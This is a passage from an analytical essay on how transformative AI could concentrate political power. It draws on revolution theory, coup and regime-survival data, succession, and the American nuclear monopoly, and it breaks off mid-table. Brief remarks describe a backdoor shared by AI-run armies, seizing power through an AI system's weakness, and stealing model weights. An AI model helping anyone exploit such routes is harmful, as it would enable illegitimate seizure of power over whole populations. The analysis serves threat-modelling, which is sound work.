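Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions, compares displaced workers with horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 without causing unrest, because horses have no social power. People have more power, but Turchin thinks the masses need counter-elites to make a revolution. Counter-elites are ambitious, well-connected people who have turned against the existing order and can organise others. Industrial machines mostly displaced people without degrees, but AI also threatens graduates, so it could produce both leaders and followers for a revolt.

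Turchin worries most about lawyers, a profession that included Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 per thousand in 2010, and a Goldman Sachs report estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He expects a severe shock to social stability over roughly a decade, followed by adjustment. The list of revolutionary lawyers is weak evidence, because it leaves out countries where a surplus of lawyers did not lead to revolt. AI might also make lawyers' skills less valuable to a movement, because software that could do their job could probably also draft a manifesto and plan a march, if the ruler let rebels use it.

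Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, and to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss senior ones. The first people to suffer would be graduates who never got the career they had trained for, while senior staff would still have jobs to protect. Jedlička imagines a similar division hardening into two political blocs, the "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI and the people it has excluded. Citizens would then be fighting one another as well as the ruler. The loyalists might help the ruler for a time, but they would have less reason to stay loyal as AI reached their own jobs.

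### Buying consent

An elite that fears revolt can pay to prevent it. In Ova's model, the elite redistributes just enough to prevent revolt, so the payments rise and fall with the threat. Governments can choose very different levels of redistribution. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In 2019 the United States and Finland had almost the same coefficient before taxes and transfers, 0.505 and 0.512. Taxes and transfers lowered it to 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland.

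Taken literally, the model rules out revolutions because the elite always pays enough to prevent them. Ova admits this and suggests that revolts would occur if the elite misjudged how much people would tolerate, but leaves that possibility for later work. Ova also expects instability when an elite refuses to pay or cannot, for example because the government has defaulted on its debts. Ova does not model job losses from AI, but automation would probably make both problems rarer, since a ruler with a fully automated economy would have plenty of money and good surveillance would give early warning of discontent.

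Abundance could also mean that a small share of national income is enough to secure people's consent. Suppose ordinary people now receive 60% of national income and AI makes the economy ten times larger. Then 6% of the new income would preserve their standard of living and 12% would double it. If a revolt would destroy half of income, a 12% share is enough to prevent one unless its chance of success exceeds 24%. The share needed may be even smaller, because people who are already comfortable have less reason to risk everything to become rich. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people alive and well off through a great deal of inequality and turmoil.

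How much redistribution reduces inequality would depend on what is taxed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of proposals, concludes that the owners of computing power, robots and similar physical capital would eventually receive nearly all income. A tax on AI software, such as a charge for each piece of text a model processes, would do the least to reduce inequality, because software would be abundant and earn a shrinking share of income.

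The main objection to relying on such payments is that the ruler can stop them. Drago and Laine argue that a regime that has bought off its people under threat of revolt can always return to repression. Long before the debate about AI, Acemoglu and Robinson pointed out in *Theory of Political Transitions* that the threat of revolution is often temporary, so redistribution today does not guarantee redistribution tomorrow. Giving people the vote is more convincing because they can use it to defend their share later.

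A temporary concession does less to prevent revolt than a lasting one. Suppose national income is 1 each year, people value each year at 90% of the year before, the elite takes 90% of income, and a revolt would permanently halve income. If the elite concedes nothing, the people's future income is worth 1 in total, while a revolt that was certain to succeed would be worth 5. They therefore revolt if the chance of success exceeds 20%, as before. If the elite hands over one full year's income and then goes back to taking 90%, waiting is worth 1.9, and the people still revolt if the chance exceeds 38%. If the chance is 50%, a lasting share of 25% would be enough to prevent a revolt, but no payment limited to one year would be.

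Full automation would make it hard to guarantee the public a lasting share of the wealth. Votes, constitutional rights and shares in AI companies all depend on someone to enforce them. If the machines that enforce the law obey the ruler, the ruler can cancel a shareholding as easily as a pension. The bargain-enforcing AI systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe might protect the public as well as partners in power, but the public would have to obtain them while the ruler still had a reason to agree.

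### When jobs disappear before the police do

The order in which AI replaces people could matter as much as the final result. Drago and Laine expect office work to go first, because software is closer to replacing people than robots are. Much of the middle class might then be out of work while police officers, soldiers and repair crews are still human. The table uses invented numbers to compare this stage with the ones before and after it. At each stage, a revolt destroys half of income.

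| Stage | Elite's share | Chance revolt succeeds | Expected share from revolt | Share without revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people have jobs | 40% | 30% | 15% | 60% | no |
| Jobs gone, police still human | 90% | 30% | 15% | 10% | yes |
| Police automated too | 99% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | no |

In the middle stage, the elite could prevent a revolt by giving up another 5% of income if people thought the arrangement would last. But if people expect automated police next year and 1% of income from then on, a revolt now is worth 1.5 times a year's income to them, with the same yearly discounting. Accepting 15% this year and 1% afterwards is worth 0.24, and even receiving all of this year's income would raise that to 1.09. Like an engineer who expects dismissal or a state that expects domination, they have a reason to act before they lose their power.

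Human police would face a similar choice, since they would be the next to lose their jobs. The ruler could try to keep them loyal with high pay. If police and soldiers made up 1% of the population, paying each of them five times the average income would take 5% of national income. But they too would know that the pay might stop once machines could replace them. Some might join a revolt, which would raise its chance of success during the transition.

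The speed of job losses also affects the danger. The Industrial Revolution took decades, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could automate work far faster, leaving people and institutions less time to adapt. In Ova's model, people compare their income with what they are used to, and revolt becomes attractive only when the gap is large enough. As their expectations fall, the gap shrinks and revolt stops being attractive. Ova estimates that a loss eight times larger than the minimum needed to make revolt attractive would keep it attractive for about four to nine years.

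Suppose income starts at 100, expectations close 30% of the gap each year, and revolt becomes attractive when income is more than 15 points below expectations. A sudden loss of 40 points keeps revolt attractive for almost three years. If the same loss is spread over ten years, at 4 points a year, the gap never exceeds 13 and revolt never becomes attractive. But at 5 points a year, the gap passes 15 in the seventh year, so Ova goes too far in concluding that no series of small losses can provoke revolution, however large the total. The model also measures loss against past income, so it leaves out graduates who never found a first job, who are among the people Turchin considers most dangerous.

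A ruler without foreign rivals could automate slowly and use transfers to soften each loss. A ruler racing another state would have less time, and might provoke unrest at home by trying to stay ahead. Unrest could also begin before many jobs were lost. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. Such an upheaval could follow from the calculation above, since people who foresee losing their leverage have reason to use it early. But they would have to agree about what was coming, and AI experts disagree about that.

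Once the police are automated, Kulveit and colleagues expect a state to be able to predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government. People could still do damage, for example by cutting power lines to data centres. If a revolt that was sure to fail would still cost the ruler 3% of income, the ruler could gain by paying people up to that much to stay calm, unless guarding the power lines cost less. The public might also matter in a power struggle among leaders. A minister planning a coup could promise people a larger share in return for their support, but would have little reason to make or keep that promise if the machines alone could determine who won.

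## Historical records of how rulers lose power

Since 1946, dictators have lost power far more often to their own ministers and officers than to popular uprisings. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examines all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and left it by non-constitutional means. He excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions to isolate cases in which someone forced the leader out. He could establish how 303 of the 316 leaders lost power.

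| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. His 205 cases therefore include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the Ghanaian officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. Coups still outnumber every other cause if one leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year.

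Soldiers also decided some of the cases in the other rows. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally he had called in Bucharest, and he ordered the security forces to clear the square. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Svolik classifies this as a popular uprising, but an army of obedient machines might have kept him in power. The coups and many of the uprisings thus depended on people who could refuse to serve. Foreign intervention did not, so it is the danger that applies most directly to a ruler with automated forces.

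Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the end of the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' falls and popular revolts for a larger share. They attribute part of this change to Western governments' new priorities. Svolik's six-decade tally therefore overstates the recent threat to dictators from insiders relative to the public.

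Rulers who have subdued their inner circle are the closest historical match for a ruler served by loyal AI. Svolik expects such rulers to lose power only for reasons unrelated to their allies. His examples are Saddam Hussein, who fell to a foreign invasion, Muammar Gaddafi, who fell to an uprising, and Joseph Stalin, who died of a stroke. If AI also made uprisings hopeless, the main threats to such a ruler's power would be foreign states and the ruler's own death.

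### How long different regimes last

A dictatorship can survive the fall of its dictator. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak replaced him from the same inner circle and the regime continued. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics replaced his circle with their own, so one autocratic regime ended and another began.

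Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. When a dictator lost power, the regime survived about half the time, and more than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. A series of successful coups could therefore change who commanded a country's AI systems without making control less concentrated.

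Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces. In a personal dictatorship, one person controls them, even if that person is a general. In a military regime, officers rule and can restrain their leader, while in a dominant-party regime the party has that role. The median regime lasted 14 years across all types, but only eight among military and personal regimes. Party regimes and monarchies lasted much longer.

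About 13% of military regimes ended each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. If those rates stayed constant, 6% of military regimes would survive for 20 years, compared with 67% of monarchies. Leaders lost office more often than regimes ended. Excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, military dictators had a 16% to 20% chance of losing office each year, and monarchs had about a 5% chance.

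One person in command of a country's AI would most resemble a personal dictator, but the eight-year figure is weak evidence that their rule would be short. Svolik's examples of rulers who subdued their allies include Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century, while the personal dictators as a group also include many who never had secure control of the army. Countries with weak institutions may also be more likely both to get a personal dictator and to lose one. The figures don't show how long a personal regime would last if its security forces could not defect.

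It is equally uncertain whether a council that controlled AI would be as durable as a ruling party. A ruling party gives thousands of ambitious people a career and a reason to wait their turn, but an automated state would need few officials and so have few posts to offer. The fragility of military regimes also depends on people, since officers who disagree can remove their leader or negotiate a return to the barracks. Machines that replaced those officers would have no factions to join and no separate military life to return to.

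How a regime ends affects what its leader will do to prevent it. Force ended more than 80% of the personal regimes that fell and more than 60% of the party regimes, but fewer than half of the military ones. Of personal dictators who lost office, 69% went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes. Leaders also fared better when democracy replaced their regime, with 60% escaping punishment or dying naturally, compared with 27% when another autocracy followed.

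This pattern would probably hold for rulers who rely on AI instead of human soldiers, because they would still fear prison. Someone who had illegally taken control of a country's AI would have good reason never to give it up, especially if the likely successor were a rival autocrat. Geddes and her colleagues suggest that such fears help explain why personal dictators start more wars.

### Attempts, successes and coups that never happen

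Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced the list of coup attempts that many later studies use. They include only open attempts, set no minimum number of deaths, and count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The online version now extends to 2026 and includes a provisional entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August. Powell and Thyne have also announced substantial revisions to the whole list, so small differences between editions mean little.

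The list contains about 490 attempts since 1950. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses it, counts 245 leaders removed by coups up to 2024, so about half of the attempts succeeded. The *Coup d'État Project*, a broader register from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of attempts, or 41% of all cases if conspiracies are included. Even the lower figure is too high, because nobody can list the plots that stayed secret or were abandoned after a single conversation.

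The success rate of coups is a poor measure of how secure rulers are. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the rate mainly reflects how much risk they will accept. This would explain why the rate has stayed near one half while the number of attempts has fallen sharply. The insider in the earlier calculation follows the same rule, rebelling only when the chance of success is above 40%.

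Suppose that plotters in two countries act only when they have an even chance of success. Over a decade, ten groups reach that point in the first country, but only one does in the second, where surveillance is better. About half of the attempts will succeed in both countries, but the first ruler faces ten times as many. A third ruler, whose defences deter everyone, adds no attempts to the historical record, and neither does a fourth whom nobody wants to remove.

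Yearly failure rates such as those of Geddes and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they include the quiet years. They still can't show whether a year was quiet because the guards were loyal, the plotters were afraid or the ruler was lucky. This gap is serious for a ruler with automated forces. AI might reduce attempts almost to zero, making the historical success rate irrelevant, or it might leave a few engineers with an excellent chance of removing the ruler, which no past record would reveal.

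Capozza's model also suggests how AI surveillance might reduce the number of coup attempts, because in the model indiscriminate terror topples regimes and selective terror protects them. Past secret police often could not tell plotters from bystanders. Software that could do so would let a ruler punish only the guilty, which would give everyone else a reason to stay out of plots. In this model, a coup depends on arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and having more plotters does not help. A handful of people with authority over an AI system could have all three.

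Forceful seizures of power tend to follow one another. Between 1945 and 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly (51%) also left it irregularly, compared with 14.5% of those who entered by regular means, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. Part of the difference must come from the countries themselves, since a state where one general can seize power is usually a state where another can. Similarly, if someone seized power by exploiting a weakness in an AI system and the weakness remained, someone else could use it to take power from them without any soldiers.

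A failed coup can strengthen a ruler. Using data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, Timoneda and co-authors find that dictators rapidly gain personal power after surviving a coup attempt. They learn from the attempt who is disloyal, and it gives them an excuse to act. This mechanism requires human rivals, but it could still operate without a human army. A chief executive or president who survived a plot could use it to justify taking sole command of the AI systems, leaving power more concentrated than before.

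### Joining the side that will win

Many coups begin with a few hundred soldiers in an army of thousands, so most of the army has to decide whether to resist, join in or wait. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. He rejects the views that it is a battle, which the stronger force wins, or a kind of election, which goes to the side that more soldiers support.

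If ten commanders each want to be on the winning side, and that will be whichever side most of them join, each will do what they expect the others to do. All ten could therefore stay loyal to a ruler they despise or defect from one they like. According to a review in War on the Rocks, officers in Ghana told Singh that their own politics had little to do with their choice, and that they felt they owed it to themselves and their soldiers to pick the likely winner.

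This explains why plotters head for the television station. A broadcast announcing the ruler's fall reaches all the commanders at once, and each knows that the others have heard it. The claim can then become true because people believe it, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to Australian Outlook's account of his findings, officers join the apparent winner partly because resistance might start a civil war, and coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A general can bluff more convincingly than a captain because other officers are used to receiving orders and news from generals.

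A coup can fail even after the plotters make a broadcast. In Benin in December 2025, about a dozen plotters captured the national television station, broadcast from it, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and the Economic Community of West African States deployed part of its standby force. Modern Ghana's *Benin’s failed coup*, by a scholar who maintains a third dataset of coups, reports that any undecided officers concluded that the loyalists would win. The case fits Singh's theory, but the foreign jets also changed the balance of force, so it can't show whether the officers' expectations or the added force decided the outcome.

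This regularity depends more on human soldiers than any of the others. A robot that obeys a fixed chain of command does so regardless of what other robots might do. A ruler who controlled such robots could survive a rumour that would have brought down a ruler with a human army, and plotters could not win by bluffing the troops. They could still try to bluff the people involved in running the robots. If changing the army's orders required approval from six of ten officials, the officials would be in the same position as the ten commanders.

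Machines instructed to obey the lawful president would also have to choose between claimants if two people claimed the office. Identical copies given the same evidence would probably choose the same person, so the whole army would change sides together or not at all. That would reduce the risk of a civil war, but it would also remove the hesitation that has given rulers time to respond.

### Rival armed forces

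Rulers have long tried to make this coordination harder by keeping several armed forces that report to them separately, such as a regular army and a presidential guard, militarised police force or militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Members of a separate force have their own commanders and privileges to defend, so they have more reason to resist a coup than to join the apparent winner. But counterbalancing angers the regular army, which may attempt a coup in response. If the forces fight and neither gives way, the coup can grow into a civil war.

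Niger's Presidential Guard has both overthrown a president and defended a ruler against a mutiny. General Abdourahamane Tiani had commanded the guard for 12 years when, in July 2023, he overthrew the president it was supposed to protect. As ruler, he gave the guard the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units lost men fighting jihadist groups. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) reports that soldiers from those front-line units were behind the mutiny of August 2026. They attacked the presidential palace and an air base in the capital, and state television went off the air for more than an hour. The guard retook the base that evening with the help of drones and troops from Russia's Africa Corps, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026). The mutineers' demands remain unclear, and some observers doubt that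 they intended a coup.

The guard removed one ruler and saved his successor, Tiani. A foreign force that had no part in the army's internal disputes also protected him. AI-controlled weapons could protect a ruler in the same way, but whoever supplied and updated them would gain the kind of influence that Russia now has in Niamey.

Some of De Bruin's findings would still apply only while people served in the forces, because human officers would resent a better-equipped guard and machines would not. Those officers might see a new robot force as the most threatening counterweight a ruler had ever built, since it could replace them altogether.

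Once both forces were automated, the benefit of keeping two would depend on how independent they were. Two robot armies that ran the same model could share a backdoor that let a plotter control both. Using different models from different suppliers would reduce that risk. But if the armies obeyed rival commanders and fought each other, neither would desert, tire or change sides out of fear, so the fight might last until one had destroyed the other. Past civil wars that followed coups are no guide to how long that would take.

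### Death and the choice of an heir

An heir has a motive to remove the ruler early, but a ruler who names no heir leaves supporters unsure about their future, and they may look for a new leader themselves. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014) compares European monarchies between 1000 and 1800 and finds that kings were less likely to be overthrown where the eldest son inherited. Everyone knew who would rule next, which gave the nobles someone to unite behind. The heir was also usually a generation younger than the king, so he could wait. A king's brother was more likely to die before inheriting, so he had more reason to rebel.

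Ending ageing would remove the succession crisis, but it would also remove an ambitious heir's main reason to be patient. The earlier calculation of an insider's choice applies here if the value of inheriting later replaces the insider's share. Suppose control is worth 100, a failed coup is worth -50, and the heir values each year at 90% of the year before. An heir who expects to inherit next year should rebel only if the chance of success is above 93%. The threshold falls to 57% if the wait is ten years, and to 33% if the ruler will never die. This leaves out whatever the heir enjoys in the meantime, which would raise all the thresholds, but they would still be lower for longer waits.

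The ruler could avoid that rival by naming no heir, but then an accident or assassination would leave no agreed successor. Svolik's tally also limits how much a ruler would gain by not ageing, because it includes 205 removals by insiders, none of which were natural deaths. This fits Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would add little to the average dictator's time in power.

Good health might still indirectly help a ruler keep power. In Smith's (2023) theory, the risk of a coup or revolt may rise when people believe a leader's health is failing. The theory predicts that a leader who mainly fears revolt will then share power more widely, while one who mainly fears a coup will rely on a smaller group. Supporters work for future rewards, and a dying ruler can promise few. A ruler who visibly did not age could promise more, provided that the supporters still had something the ruler needed.

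Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz find in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that most modern dictatorships continue after a dictator dies naturally in office. The most powerful people at that moment generally benefit from the existing system, so they share an interest in agreeing on a successor. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad spent his last years removing potential challengers to his son Bashar and assembling generals, businessmen and party officials who would support him. Bashar, who had trained as an eye doctor, took over in 2000 and ruled until 2024.

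Dictators who die in office, however, are the ones whom nobody managed to overthrow, so their regimes were probably already stronger than average. Some of these regimes still end when the dictator dies. After President René Barrientos of Bolivia died in 1969, the head of the army, General Alfredo Ovando, seized power from the constitutional successor, and Geddes and her colleagues record this as the end of the regime.

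These smooth successions depended on human officials agreeing to cooperate. If machines replaced those officials, no one would need to agree, and the outcome would depend on the instructions the ruler had left. Machines that obeyed those instructions would have stopped Ovando. They could also keep an heir's name secret until the ruler died, so that no one had a reason to hasten the death.

A dead ruler cannot clarify ambiguous instructions left for AI systems or change ones that no longer make sense, and the heirs might fight over who had the right to interpret them. The systems would also need a way to confirm that the ruler had died. Whoever controlled that evidence could hide the ruler's death and keep issuing orders in the ruler's name, or report a false death and inherit early.

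## Historical records of how states respond to a dominant power

Foreign states rarely removed the dictators in Svolik's tally, but few of those dictators were strong enough to alarm the great powers. How other states treated the United States is a better guide to how rivals might respond to a state that dominated AI, because the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and had no military equal after 1991.

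### What the nuclear monopoly could do

Between July 1945 and August 1949 the United States could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but it probably could not have won a quick war. It had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack when he took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948. No crew hit its target, and about half the bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away.

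*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes American plans for a war with the Soviet Union. Planners expected the Soviet army, which had about 175 divisions, to overrun continental Europe within six months, or perhaps two. The Air Force would bomb Soviet industry from bases such as those in Britain and Egypt while the United States mobilised. In 1949 a military study, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

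Some officers and officials nevertheless wanted the option of attacking first. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the proposal to President Truman and left the decision to him. Many officers also assumed that the Soviet Union would attack without warning once it could, which made striking first look like self-defence.

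The most public calls for war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in August that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the argument that the United States should attack because its superiority would never be greater and the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs. The theory of preventive war attributes the same reasoning to declining states.

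Gentile gives mainly moral and political reasons why preventive war never became policy. Striking first offended an American ideal, and nobody had settled what Soviet behaviour would justify it. Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace", though Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs project later ideas about deterrence onto the 1940s. Timing probably mattered too. American experts had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* also says the Soviet test came far earlier than Washington had thought possible. A government that expected its monopoly to last several more years had little reason to start a terrible war in 1948, and after the Soviet test an attack could no longer preserve that monopoly.

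The United States also gained little by using its atomic monopoly to make threats. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, listed war among four possible courses of action. It judged that American forces could deliver a powerful blow, but stated that the country was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

### How the Soviet Union and China responded

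Soviet atomic espionage began long before the first bomb existed. An agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build one, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944, later gave the Soviet Union key information about implosion, a method of detonating the bomb. Stolen information was useful only once Soviet leaders believed it and could spare the resources to act on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes a British report on how to build a bomb that reached Moscow in October 1941. The German army was advancing on the city and the intelligence chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick, so nobody acted on the report.

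Hiroshima led Stalin to order a crash programme to build a bomb, and the physicist in charge, Igor Kurchatov, could have anything he asked for, according to The New York Review of Books. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or looking for uranium. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen information, though more slowly.

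The United States also tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that his country controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American forces had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy, and Groves had ordered the bombing of a uranium metal plant near Berlin. But a Soviet team found another 100 tons in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone. The Soviet Union found enough uranium once it was willing to pay almost any price for it.

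Before it had an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union avoided war with the United States but did not submit to it. It withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped its request for an occupation zone in Japan. In June 1948 it cut the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin, but when Western aircraft kept the city supplied, it gave up the blockade rather than start a war. It also kept its hold on Eastern Europe and an army that could threaten the rest of the continent. Stalin became harder to bargain with after Hiroshima, apparently because he thought one concession would invite demands for more.

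China took a greater risk in November 1950, when it attacked American forces in Korea even though the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none. Its leaders had sought Soviet support first, partly to make an American nuclear attack less likely. They came to doubt Soviet protection during the 1950s, began their own nuclear programme in 1955 and tested a bomb in 1964.

### Atomic bombs compared with AI

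A monopoly on AI could resemble the nuclear monopoly, in which the leader misjudged how long its lead would last, spies shortened that lead, and control of a scarce material delayed rivals only for a limited time. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived too. Theft could be even more useful than it was in the 1940s. The Soviet Union still needed mines, reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers to build a bomb with Fuchs's information, whereas someone who stole a model's weights and already had enough chips could run the model at once.

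However, catching up in AI may offer less protection than catching up in nuclear weapons. TIME pointed out in 1945 that 500 bombs could be as decisive as 50,000, so a second nuclear state could offset much of the leader's advantage with a far smaller arsenal. But if a better AI system could always find weaknesses in a slightly worse one, owning the second-best system might not protect a country's computers or armed forces. AI may also help design its successor, which a bomb cannot do, and so widen the leader's advantage over time.

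A dominant AI power could also do more with its lead than the United States could with its nuclear monopoly. The United States could destroy Soviet cities with atomic bombs, but it still needed an army to occupy the country, police its people and run its factories. Transformative AI might supply the soldiers, police and workers, so the fact that the nuclear monopoly didn't lead to world domination is weak evidence that an AI monopoly wouldn't either.

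American restraint depended partly on who controlled the atomic bombs. Truman kept them out of military hands in peacetime, and a general who publicly urged an attack lost his post. A single ruler with obedient AI systems might have no superior, voters or officials to impose similar restraint. A rival's nuclear progress was also easier to detect. The United States learned of the first Soviet test from air samples, but there is no similar way to detect a secret AI training run.

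### When states attack a rival's programme

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including the attacks that leaders considered but rejected makes it possible to compare the rivals that states attacked with those they left alone.

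*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later survey by Fuhrmann, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. Allied forces attacked a plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were surprise raids outside a continuing war. The survey also lists about ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other but did not, including the United States and China in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union and South Africa in the 1970s, and India and Pakistan in the 1980s.

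States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if they had already fought that country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Other researchers repeated the analysis with the original data and obtained the same result for previous fighting. This confirms the calculation but does not show that previous fighting causes such attacks.

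Fuhrmann and Kreps also find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. But India called off an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military costs. These cases may be exceptions to the average pattern, or leaders may have given respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

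The three factors give some reason for concern about attacks on AI projects. The United States and China fought in Korea, their interests diverge and China is autocratic, so an American attack on a Chinese project would fit all three. A Chinese attack on an American project would fit two. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and almost no state has attacked a nuclear power's programme. The Soviet Union considered bombing Chinese facilities in 1969 but did not. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during a war, and missed.

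The number of targets also matters. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, so one successful raid could delay the whole programme. The leading AI developers, by contrast, use many data centres. A data centre could still be attacked even if its purpose were civilian. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful use and international inspectors monitored it.

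### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's pattern because Iran was an autocracy without nuclear weapons and had exchanged missile and air strikes with Israel the year before. They also show that a strong enough attacker may strike even a country with many nuclear sites.

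The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but estimates of how long they set back its nuclear program differed widely. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Both estimates came from the government that had carried out some of the attacks, and it remained uncertain what Iran would choose to rebuild. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. Afterwards, international inspectors could not confirm where it was, and Iran suspended its cooperation with them.

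The attackers had therefore destroyed equipment and lost information at the same time. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, had warned that such attacks can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security. A lack of information also limited the American bombing of Iraq in 1991, which missed some nuclear sites that the United States did not know about. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, about eight months after the first strikes. An attacker that relies on delaying a programme may have to keep attacking, even against a much weaker country.

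This is a bad sign for mutual assured AI malfunction. Rebuilding an enrichment plant takes specialised equipment that foreigners can sometimes track, but a developer with saved copies of its models would need only other computers, which it might hide better the second time.

### Peace and war under one dominant power

After the Soviet Union collapsed, political scientists disagreed about whether unipolarity, a system with only one great power, would be peaceful. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that it would be both peaceful and durable. He reasoned that the United States was so far ahead that no other country could hope to challenge it, which removed the rivalry for first place that had caused many great wars. He also argued that geography discouraged challengers, because China, Russia, Japan and Germany were close to one another and far from the United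 States. Any of them that armed to balance American power would alarm its neighbours first.

Wohlforth's main evidence was the size of the United States' lead over other countries. He and Stephen Brooks wrote in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) that the United States would spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined. As he had predicted, no military alliance formed against the United States in the first two decades after 1991.

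Nuno Monteiro, whose theory of secret arming was described earlier, replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that peace among great powers does not mean peace in general. A weak state that quarrels with the only great power has no other to protect it, so it may seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack to stop it. Monteiro compared how often great powers had been at war when there were several, two, or only one.

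| Distribution of power | Share of years great powers spent at war | Yearly chance of a new war involving a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | 18% | 4.2% |
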